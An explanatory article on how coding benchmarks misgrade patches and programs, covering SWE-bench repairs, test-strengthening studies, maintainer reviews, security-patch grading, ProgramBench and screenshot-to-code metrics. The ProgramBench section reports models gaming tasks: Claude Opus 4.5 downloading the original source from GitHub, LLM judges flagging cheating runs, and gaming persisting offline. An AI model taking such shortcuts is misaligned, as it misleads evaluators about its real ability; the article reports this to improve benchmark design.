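| The tests enforce an unstated requirement | 119 | 22 |
| The tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| The instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The team changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), though not all of these had necessarily been producing wrong grades. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to make the grader run just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. Unstated requirements and contradictions together account for 156 tasks, or 21% of the total.

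Some of the grading faults did reject correct patches. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, every correct patch has to update a sample settings file. The hidden tests also change that file, and the old grader couldn't apply their changes on top of the model's version, so it failed the patch without testing it. This kind of conflict invalidated 44 runs by two models. The new grader restores the file before adding the tests.

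To deal with unstated requirements, the engineers required the instructions to state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how to implement it. They didn't change tests to fit the instructions, and they removed a task if its test was at fault.

One repair concerned vuls, a security scanner that had to list the applications on a Mac. When the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the hidden test expected `Sample`, but the models' patches reported `Sample.app`, the folder's name. The original instructions were to keep names exactly as they were. None of the systems the team ran on the original version solved the task. After the team added an instruction to remove `.app`, all five systems they tried solved it.

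A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the reference patch, tested each repair by writing a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. One passing solution is good evidence that the instructions now contain enough information, but it doesn't prove that every other correct solution would pass.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four, and the other ten systems scored between 87.2% and 99.1%. Newer models, more detailed instructions and the removal of 89 tasks could also have contributed to the rise from 80.3%, so it doesn't measure how many correct patches the old tests rejected. The 27 tasks with repaired instructions allow a more direct comparison. In the original version, 18 of them went unsolved by every system the team ran, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.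 Dan and colleagues also blocked access to GitHub during the new runs so that the models couldn't look up the fixes, but the models may still have memorized some of them in training.

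## Passing patches that stronger tests or maintainers reject

Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, has a `PolyFit` function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. One SWE-bench task asks for it to handle missing data. A correct fix ignores every row in which x or y is missing. IBM's SWE-1.0 agent wrote an incorrect patch that passed the hidden tests. The patch removed the missing values from each column separately, and raised an error if the two columns then had different lengths.

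Zhu and colleagues print the test that should have caught it. The test blanks out five whole rows, so x and y are always missing together, and removing the blanks from each column separately does no harm. Other data would expose the mistake:

| Row | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | missing | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | missing |

With both gaps, each column has three values left, so the patch would pair 3 with 20 and 4 with 30 and fit the wrong curve without any error or warning. If row 2 had the only gap, the columns would have different lengths and the patch would stop with an error.

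*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench. It runs each new test on the reference patch and on a model's patch, and flags the task if the results differ. Two of the researchers then decided whether the original tests had been too weak. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

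*UTBoost* also found 79 wrong patches in Verified that had passed because of faults in the grader. The grader searches the log for the names of passing tests, and it misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name.

### Writing wrong patches to find weak tests

Developers write tests to confirm that their own fix works, and have little reason to anticipate every mistake someone else might make. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 in two stages to look for those mistakes.

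The first stage deals with coverage, meaning which lines of code the tests run. The model reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes new tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, the system traces which lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model adds tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

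A test can run a line of code without detecting that its result is wrong. In the second stage, the model therefore writes mutants, altered versions of the reference patch that are meant to be wrong but still pass the existing tests. One task from Astropy, an astronomy library, involves a file format that marks missing values with "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant that accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No" passed because the tests used only the first two.

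Some mutants are harmless, so the system takes a majority vote of three model verdicts on whether each mutant behaves differently. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, the model adds a test that it fails. If a harmless mutant fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

The researchers ran the final tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all from the 30 highest-scoring systems. These tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%), while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

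Most of the effect came from asking for more tests. The first batch lowered scores by 10.3 points on average. Adding tests for the missed lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding tests for the mutants increased it to 14.6.

Two of the researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches and sorted them by type of error:

| Error | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Fix that handles the main case but misses others | 35 |
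| Wrong type of data | 7 |
| Mistake at the limit of a range | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

This list describes the mistakes well, but it has no category for correct patches that the new tests rejected, so it doesn't measure how often the new tests are wrong.

### Fewer false accepts, more false rejects

The researchers also read the new tests for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, some of these tests were tied to the reference patch, despite steps meant to prevent this. The researchers corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Without those 53 tasks, there are 1,683 rejections (15.2%), so almost a quarter of the total depends on the corrections being right.

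*SWE-ABS* reports the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that this is the share of tasks with a problematic new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Nobody has measured the latter.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django task asks the developer to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but patches from 25 models don't. Those patches work when the password is stored as text but fail when it is stored as a number. The new test uses a number, so it rejects all 25. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably call this either a missed case or an unstated requirement.

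Wu and colleagues also note that when a patch must pass every test, adding tests can only shrink the set of patches that pass. Stronger tests therefore can't correct the false rejects described in the previous section. In another Astropy task, the model loosened its own test to check only for key words in an error message, but the developers' original test requires one exact wording. A patch that worded the message differently would have failed the original test before the new tests ran.

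In the notation of the first section, adding tests lowers the false-accept rate a and may raise the false-reject rate r. Suppose 60% of a model's patches are correct:

| Tests | r | a | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 70% |
| Strengthened | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 52% |

The score falls by 18 points, although the original was only 10 points too high. The drop after strengthening a benchmark's tests is therefore a poor estimate of how inflated its scores were, unless someone also checks how many correct patches the new tests reject.

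When a patch passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference patch, it is often unclear whether the patch is wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an audit with PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which the two patches behave differently. It flagged 260 of 877 passing patches. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify which behaviour was right.

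### Maintainers as graders

A project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to merge into the official code, can settle some of these questions. They know what the project is for, and they judge qualities that tests usually don't measure, such as whether the code is readable.

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

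METR asked the maintainers to review each patch as they would in real life, and to accept it or request changes. It didn't tell them who had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them the patches had passed a test-based grader. It also asked them not to mark a patch down for not including tests.

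The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written reference patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats the other 32% as noise in the reviews, so it divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

METR reports an average gap between the tests and the maintainers of 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Together, the two gaps imply these averages for the AI patches:

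| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted for the human patches | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

On these averages, maintainers would reject about four in ten passing patches even after the adjustment. METR summarizes the share as roughly half.

Dividing by 0.68 applies the correction formula from the first section with r = 0.32 and a = 0. This assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. The 0.68 comes from only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty.

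The gap also varied between projects. After adjustment, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference could be due to the projects or to the reviewers. Reviewers from outside a project disagree too. In a study cited by Wu and colleagues, five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all agreed on only 118.

### Why the maintainers said no

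METR asked for the main reason behind each rejection:

| Reason | What it means | Is the test result a false accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs | Yes |
| Breaks other code | The patch resolves the issue but damages something else | Yes |
| Code quality | The code is wordy or ignores the project's standards | Only if the benchmark is meant to measure quality |

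All three reasons were common enough to matter, but the mix changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but also had more passing patches that didn't resolve the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, many more patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. GPT-5 wrote clearly lower-quality code than the Claude models.

Some of the rejected patches would have worked for the person who reported the bug, so the 24-point gap is not an estimate of how many passing patches give wrong results.

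METR tried a more lenient standard to see if maintainers were rejecting patches over small faults. It counted a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still about half of their test scores.

Another objection, which METR raises itself, is that the models had no chance to revise. A human contributor whose code doesn't follow the project's style would normally get a comment, fix it and resubmit. METR says it isn't claiming that the models are incapable of passing review, and better instructions or one round of feedback might remove many of the rejections for quality. This doesn't make the tests a better grader, because SWE-bench also grades the first version of a patch.

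METR also notes that it studied part of one benchmark, with one set of agent tools, and that newer models may do better. It found that maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it calls this evidence weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release.

### One unfair rejection in 27, or flaws in most tasks

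METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI's audit, described in the previous section, found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it examined (59.4%).

The two samples differ in several ways:

| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examined | Patches that models had written | Issues and their tests |
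| Question | Is this failed patch good enough to merge? | Could this task fail a correct patch? |
| How the cases came up | In a pilot and a later check, without random selection | o3 didn't solve the task consistently in 64 runs |
| Size | 27 issues from three projects | 138 tasks from the full benchmark |

If a model fails a flawed task because its patch is wrong, OpenAI still counts the task as flawed, but METR does not count the rejection as unfair. OpenAI also chose tasks in a way that made unfair tests more likely, while METR included patches from weaker models, which more often fail because their code is wrong.

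METR's method can also miss unfair rejections. If a test fails a patch for using a different function name, and a maintainer then turns it down for untidy code, METR doesn't count the patch as valid, even if it fixes the bug. These maintainers turned down a third of the human patches, so this could easily happen.

With only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%, even if METR had chosen them at random. That range includes OpenAI's minimum of 16.4% for the full benchmark, so the two results are compatible. METR's check is some evidence that most of the failed patches in its three projects weren't ready to merge. When METR corrected its main result for the 3.7%, the gap hardly changed. OpenAI's audit is much better evidence that many tasks have unfair tests, but it can't show what share of correct patches those tests reject.

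### Security patches that stop the crash

Benchmarks for security patches often use a much weaker test than SWE-bench does. A security bug report usually includes a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash, and many benchmarks pass a patch if that input no longer causes the crash. SEC-bench, which has 300 tasks in C and C++, tests each patch with a single such input. GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of the tasks, according to *PatchBench* (2026), which warns that a patch could pass by suppressing the crash or by breaking something else.

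In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) measured the difference on 112 old bugs from 84 projects. They first checked that each patched program compiled, handled the crashing input ten times without crashing, and passed the project's existing tests. They then ran the tests the developers had added with their own fix.

One of the bugs is in PHP's `range()` function, which makes a list of the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated the empty list as text. The developers corrected the function's check of its input types. A more defensive patch throws an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number. Only the developers' new test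 detects this error.

Here are the results for three Claude models on all 112 bugs:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Also passed the developers' tests | Stopped the crash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | 49 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 54 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 68 | 33 |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash (33 of 101) failed the developers' tests. Some of these may leave the security flaw in place, while others, like the defensive PHP patch, stop the crash but break a legitimate feature. A few may be correct, since Le and colleagues acknowledge that developers' tests can be too narrow. The tests already in the projects were little help, since between 95% and 97% of each model's patches passed them.

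The gap grows if the agent can see the input that the grader will use. In the Go projects, this input is a short readable program. Giving it to Sonnet 4.0 raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

The developers' tests also led the grader to reject correct patches. For one bug in the web framework Fiber, an agent wrote a correct fix and updated an existing test to cover it. The developers had changed the same test file, so the grader couldn't add their version and recorded a failure. Such clashes affected about 32% of the cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the developers' versions, much as SWE-Bench Pro V2 does.

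A dispute over a study by the software company 1Password shows how much a result can depend on the standard for success. The study, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), tested two models on six complex vulnerabilities and counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program's behaviour. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) reports that 26.0% of the patches met this standard. A later review, which excluded patches that seemed to copy the official fix, found that 86% (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the one exploit supplied with each task.

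The review also criticized the study because some of its prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work. That may have lowered the 26% figure, but it can't explain why the study's patches do so much better when the grader tries only one exploit. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, advises anyone buying a patching tool to ask the vendor which kind of check produced its score.

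## ProgramBench: matching the behaviour of a reference executable

A bug fix has to fit into an existing project, and its hidden tests often depend on that project's design choices, such as the name of a function. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking the model for a whole program and testing only the program's external behaviour.

Meta released ProgramBench in May 2026. Each of its 200 tasks starts from an open-source command-line program. The smaller programs include `jq`, which extracts data from JSON files. The larger ones include the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

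The model receives the compiled program, which it can run but not read, along with the user documentation and any sample files it might be unable to make itself, such as images. It has up to six hours to write source code and a build script. The grader builds the new program and runs hidden tests that check what it prints, which files it creates, and its exit code, a number that signals success or failure.

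The model can choose any language and any design. Yang and colleagues tried nine models, which used the original program's language in only half of 1,800 runs. A grader that compared source code would have rejected nearly all of the solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests. These solutions had a median length of 1,173 lines of code, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and most had no more than three code files.

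ProgramBench still has a reference solution, but the grader uses only its behaviour. This resembles Weyuker and Davis's pseudo-oracle, except that the model being tested can also run the reference program on any input. The test inputs are hidden from the model.

The tests don't measure speed or memory use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a program could pass while running orders of magnitude slower than the original.

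### Keeping the source code out of reach

The task becomes trivial if the model can find the original source code. In an early trial, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out which project its program came from and downloaded the code from GitHub.

The team first tried allowing internet access, telling models not to cheat, and using LLM judges to catch violations. Nine judges, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reviewed the record of every run. The team flagged a run if at least five judges classified it as cheating, which happened on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini.

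The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the first three models. Some split votes are likely with nine judges. If each judge independently made a mistake on 5% of runs, about 37% of votes would not be unanimous (1 − 0.95⁹), though the majority would almost always be right.

The judges disagreed mainly because a rule was unclear. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 read the code of third-party libraries already stored on the machine. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't. In another, it read the project's public documentation online, which four judges called cheating and five didn't. Adding more judges wouldn't settle such cases, because someone first has to decide what the rule forbids.

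The team therefore blocked internet access and set the original program's permissions so that the model can't open the file and convert it back into source code. These measures may not be enough. According to Snorkel AI (2026), which runs another coding benchmark, the ProgramBench team has since reported models gaming the tasks even without the internet.

### Turning observed behaviour into tests

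Most of the projects lacked suitable tests. Of the 200, 59 had none, and the rest mostly tested internal functions that a new program wouldn't have. The team had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tests in five steps:

1. Explore the original. The agent reads its source code, documentation and existing tests, and runs it on various inputs.
2. Turn what it observes into assertions, conditions that another program must also meet. The agent also reuses any existing tests that work from the outside, which supply about a fifth of the total.
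3. Raise the coverage. The agent measures which lines of the original's source code the tests run, and writes more tests for the lines they miss.
4. Strengthen weak tests. A linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code, flags tests that check only the exit code, for example, or that accept either of two outputs. The agent then revises them.
5. Discard bad tests. The system drops any test that the original doesn't pass every time, and any test that a dummy program passes.

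One test for DuckDB, a database program, loads a table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200, and asks for the names with values above 150. The output has to contain "Bob" but not "Alice". A correct program can therefore lay out its table differently and still pass, but a program that wrongly prints "Bob" twice would also pass. The linter has a rule against searching for text shorter than 15 characters, which this test breaks, so weak tests can apparently remain in the suite after the fourth step.

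A test for FFmpeg creates a short silent recording, runs the program to copy it, and checks that the copy is identical. This is a metamorphic relation, so the test doesn't need the original program's output.

The linter cut the average share of a task's tests that a dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. The last step removes the tests that the dummy program still passes.

A reader of *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique from May 2026, noticed that 79 of one task's tests, about 10%, were marked as failing on the reference executable, and took this as a sign that the tests were bad. ProgramBench ignores these tests when grading, so they can't cause it to reject a correct program, but they do show how often the agent's first attempt at a test is wrong or unreliable.

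The finished benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. On a sample of 100 tasks, the generated tests run 79.7% of the original program's lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Most of the developers' suites were not designed to test the whole program, so Yang and colleagues also looked at 12 projects whose suites were. Median coverage there was 67.0% for the generated tests and 73.4% for the developers' tests. The generated tests covered more in six of these projects, but over ten percentage points less in four, including FFmpeg.

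### Can the model discover every expected output?

One of the programs, `jplot`, draws charts in a terminal, where every point must occupy a whole row of text. Suppose a point belongs 5.7 rows up. One implementation might round down and draw it in row 5, while another rounds to the nearest row and draws it in row 6. Both charts are reasonable, but a test that compares the exact text would accept only one.

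Yang and colleagues reply that the model can run the original, so it can discover any output that a test expects. For `jplot`, this is mostly right. The model can plot a few points and see where they land:

| Rounding rule | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always down | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| To the nearest row, halves up | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| To the nearest row, halves to the even row | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

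The points at 5.2, 5.5 and 5.7 rule out rounding down, but only the one at 6.5 distinguishes between the other two rules. Python's built-in `round` rounds halves to the nearest even number, while the usual C function rounds positive halves up. A model that didn't test 6.5 could easily pick the wrong rule when writing the program in another language.

The reply is weaker when there are too many possible inputs to try them all. A program with 20 on/off options has over a million combinations. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code to see which combinations the program handles differently, but the model being graded has to guess.

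A model may also see an output without knowing how to reproduce it. GROMACS, another of the programs, simulates molecules, and the last digit of a result can depend on the order in which the program adds numbers. A model can see that digit but may be unable to work out the order. Graders of numerical code allow a tolerance for this reason.

The reply fails if the model doesn't know which command to run. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives the example of `seqtk`, a tool for processing biological sequences, whose hidden tests use two commands that the supplied documentation doesn't mention. One is `kfreq`, and the model can observe what it does only by guessing the name or remembering it from the public source code. As with the Django parameter `edit_only`, the test then partly measures memory.

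Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and reported that no test used an undocumented option or command. The `seqtk` example suggests they missed at least one case.

The audit also looked for tests that depend on rounding or similar details. It identified five tasks where this could plausibly happen, including `jplot` and GROMACS, but a manual inspection found no such tests. The list may be too short, because the benchmark also includes `jp2a`, which turns photographs into text by choosing a character for each level of brightness. That requires much the same rounding as drawing a chart. Such tests are probably rare, but the audit doesn't rule them out.

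Many failures occur simply because the model doesn't investigate carefully or forgets what it found. In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe attempts to rebuild `gomplate`, a program that fills in templates. It has a large library of functions, but its short introductory documentation shows only a few. GPT-5.5 found the full list on its fourth turn but never mentioned six groups of functions again and left them out of its program, which caused 126 test failures.

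Their remedy is to split the work between two agents. The first investigates the original by testing extreme inputs, combinations of options and ways to trigger errors, then writes a specification. The second writes the program from that specification, but can still run the original to fill in gaps. Across four models, this increased the share of tests passed by 6.9% to 21.3%, so investigating the original can reveal much of the behaviour the models had been missing.

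### Should the copy include the accidents?

Suppose a calculator prints 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2, as some programs do because of rounding. A replacement that prints 0.3 would fail a hidden test that expects the original's output, even though most people would prefer 0.3.

ProgramBench's instructions require identical behaviour, so the replacement is wrong by that standard. Yang and colleagues also argue that separating meaningful behaviour from accidents is too subjective to do for 200 programs. The eighth decimal place rarely matters, but it might when calculating a satellite's path. Similarly, a replacement with a clearer error message will break a company's scripts if they search for the exact wording of the original.

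This is a good argument for someone who wants a drop-in replacement. It is less convincing if the score is meant to show how well models can build software from scratch, because someone who just wants a good calculator has no reason to want the longer number. Yang and colleagues write that solutions that fail are "definitively incorrect", but this is true only if "correct" means behaving the same as the original. If it means doing the job well, some of those failures may be false rejects.

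MirrorCode, a similar benchmark, tries to avoid the problem by choosing its programs by hand. According to Yang and colleagues, its early results covered four programs that a human engineer could feasibly rebuild, because their documentation was close to a full specification. This leaves fewer accidental behaviours for the model to copy, but vetting 200 programs this way would take a lot of work.

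### Every test, 95% of them, or an average

ProgramBench counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test. It also reports the average share of tests passed and how many tasks are "almost resolved", meaning the program passes at least 95% of the tests.

The benchmark's website, ProgramBench (2026), calls the average "extremely misleading" because every task includes very easy tests, such as checking whether an option exists. Suppose a file converter has 770 tests, of which 500 cover options, help text and error messages, and 270 cover the conversion itself. A program that can't convert anything could score 65%. The average can also understate how well a program works. If a program converts every file correctly but leaves out a blank line that the original prints at the end, it might fail most of the 270 conversion tests.

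A program can also count as almost resolved with hundreds of failed tests, since the threshold is 95% and the largest task has 14,645 tests. A program could fail 732 of those and still meet the threshold.

Requiring a program to pass every test avoids these problems but makes the score very sensitive to bad tests. If one test in a thousand were impossible to anticipate, and these tests were spread at random, a task with 770 tests would have a 54% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999⁷⁷⁰). Bad tests probably cluster in a few tasks, as in `seqtk`, so fewer tasks would be affected.

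*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposes giving each test a weight, such as 100 for an essential feature and 1 for an obscure one. One bad test would then hardly change the score. But someone would have to set the weights, which again requires deciding which behaviour matters.

Here are the results for five of the nine models in the original paper:

| Model | Passed every test | Passed at least 95% | Average share passed |
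|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 36.6% |

All the models tied on the main score because none had solved a task. Opus 4.7 ranks first by the 95% threshold, but Opus 4.6 has the highest average.

Some readers concluded that the benchmark was impossible. John Yang told Snorkel AI that people had said much the same about SWE-bench. Within a week of the release, GPT-5.5 solved one task, `cmatrix`, which fills the terminal with falling characters. At its highest reasoning setting, it also passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of the tasks.

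Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, adds that two settings of the model solved `cmatrix`, one in C and the other in Python. The program's falling characters are random, so the system would have discarded any test of the exact picture because its results would vary from run to run. This may have made `cmatrix` easier to solve than it looks.

Scores have risen slowly since then. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model solved 14 of the 200 tasks (7.0%), placing it third among 66 models. Each solved task proves that its tests can be passed. The tasks that nobody has solved could be very difficult, or they could contain a test like the one for `kfreq`.

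### ProgramBench Vetted

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 new tasks of the same kind. Vetto builds such tasks itself, so it has an interest in showing that its process is better than the original one. It says that its audit of the released benchmark found failures in four areas:

- Duplicate tests, which give credit for the same behaviour more than once.
- Faults in the environment that the model works in.
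- Ways to score points without doing the intended work.
- Unfair tests.

In Vetto's process, researchers first choose a program. Five leading models then write tests for it across up to 15 separate attempts. As in the original, the process keeps a test only if the reference program passes it and a dummy program fails it. It then removes duplicate tests and tests that a broader test already covers.

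LLM agents judge each part of the task, including the build, the environment and the tests. If an agent finds a fault that seems repairable, another agent tries to fix it and sends the task back to the agent that found the fault. A person steps in when repeated repairs fail, and people make the final decision on every task. Other agents try to cheat so that Vetto can close any loopholes they find.

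Removing duplicates matters most when the score is the share of tests passed. If 100 of a task's 770 tests check the same help message, that message is worth 13% of the score. Removing them makes no difference when a program has to pass every test, because a program that passes one copy will pass the others. Vetto also wants to use the tasks for training, where a model earns a reward for partial progress, so the share matters more to Vetto.

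Using 15 attempts instead of one should also uncover more of the original's behaviour. That makes it harder for an incomplete copy to pass, but increases the chance of finding another command like `kfreq`. The judges and human reviewers then have to recognize that the model being graded could not reasonably find that command.

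## Web pages from screenshots: comparing the rendered result

ProgramBench lets a model run the program it has to copy, but in screenshot-to-code tasks the model gets only a picture of a web page. It writes HTML and CSS, the languages that define a page's content and appearance, and a browser renders the result. The grader then compares the rendered page with the original screenshot.

It could compare the code of the two pages instead, but different code often produces the same page. A browser draws these two lines identically unless a style rule treats them differently:

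```
<div><p>Free delivery</p></div>
<section><p>Free delivery</p></section>
```

Code from live websites is an especially poor reference, because build tools fill it with scrambled names and extra wrappers. *DOne* (2026) therefore uses cleaned-up code when it needs a reference. *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known benchmark for this task, uses 484 real web pages and compares only the rendered results.

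Suppose the target is a shop's page, 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, with ten blocks of black text on white. One block is a paragraph 600 pixels wide and 100 high, and another is the price, $49.99. Two models each make one mistake. The first puts the paragraph 10 pixels too low, which few people would notice. The second writes the price as $19.99, which could cost the shop $30 on every sale.

### Pixels, structure and embeddings

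The simplest measure is the average difference in brightness between matching pixels:

D = (1/N) · Σ |r − g|

Here r and g are the brightness of the same pixel in the target and the copy, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of pixels. If letters cover 15% of the paragraph, moving it changes about 15,000 of the page's 800,000 pixels, so D is about 0.019. Changing a digit 12 pixels wide and 20 high affects at most 240 pixels, so D is at most 0.0003. The harmless shift in position therefore raises D more than 60 times as much as the serious error in the digit.

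Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. For a window x in the target and the same window y in the copy:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. The page's score is the average over all windows, and *ComUICoder* (2026) uses it as a sign of consistent layout.

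Moving the paragraph barely changes the brightness or contrast of most windows, so the formula reduces to roughly σₓᵧ/σ², the correlation between the two patterns. This correlation is close to zero when the lines of text no longer coincide. The affected windows cover about 8% of the page, so SSIM falls to about 0.92. The wrong digit affects less than 0.1% of the windows, so SSIM stays above 0.999.

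CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns each image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The grader compares the embeddings a and b of the two screenshots by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two pictures of similar shops will have similar embeddings even if many details differ. Si and colleagues also paint over all the text before computing the embeddings, because they check the text separately. This removes the price, so the wrong digit doesn't affect the CLIP score. The moved paragraph hardly affects the score either.

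CLIP scores are rarely very low, even for poor copies. The worst method Si and colleagues tested scored 12.3 out of 100 for reproducing the page's blocks of text, but 78.4 on CLIP. The best method scored 93.0 for text blocks and 90.4 on CLIP.

### Matching blocks of text

Si and colleagues added four measures that compare the pages piece by piece. The grader detects the blocks of text in both screenshots and pairs them by the similarity of their text. It then computes these scores:

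| Measure | Formula | Paragraph 10 pixels too low | Price of $19.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block match | Area of paired blocks / area of all blocks, counting both pages | 1 | 1 |
| Text | 2 × shared characters / total characters in both blocks | 1 | 0.983 |
| Position | 1 − the larger of the horizontal and vertical shifts, as fractions of the page | 0.999 | 1 |
| Colour | Closeness of the text colours, by a formula based on human colour vision | 1 | 1 |

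The last three are averages over all pairs of blocks. The moved paragraph has a position score of 1 − 10/800, or 0.9875. The wrong price shares five of its six characters with the right one, so its text score is 10/12, or 0.83. The other nine blocks score 1 in both cases.

These measures penalize the wrong price more than the moved paragraph, but 0.983 still looks like the score of an excellent page. Averaging the four measures with CLIP, as *PrismaCoder* (2026) does, raises it to 0.997. If the price were part of a 100-character sentence, the page's text score would be 0.999. A price of $94.99 contains all the right characters, so it would get full marks if the formula ignores their order, as it usually does.

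Separate scores are more useful for finding what a model does badly. In *DOne*'s tests, an earlier system called DCGen did fairly well on block match because it put generic placeholders in the right places, but its colour score was below 0.07.

Si and colleagues also asked people which of two copies was closer to the target, then fitted a statistical model to predict their choices from the five measures. The model predicted 79.9% of new comparisons correctly. Position and block match had the most weight, while text similarity had a negative weight. People seem to pay little attention to the text, though they probably don't prefer wrong text, since the measures overlap and this can distort the weights. Si and colleagues conclude that human ratings shouldn't be treated as the final standard. Someone who glances at two copies of our shop page could easily miss the wrong price.

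In another test, people compared 100 of GPT-4V's copies with the original pages, without knowing which was which, and thought the copy was better designed in 64% of cases. A similarity score counts these improvements as errors, which is correct if a designer wants an exact copy but not if the user just wants a good page.

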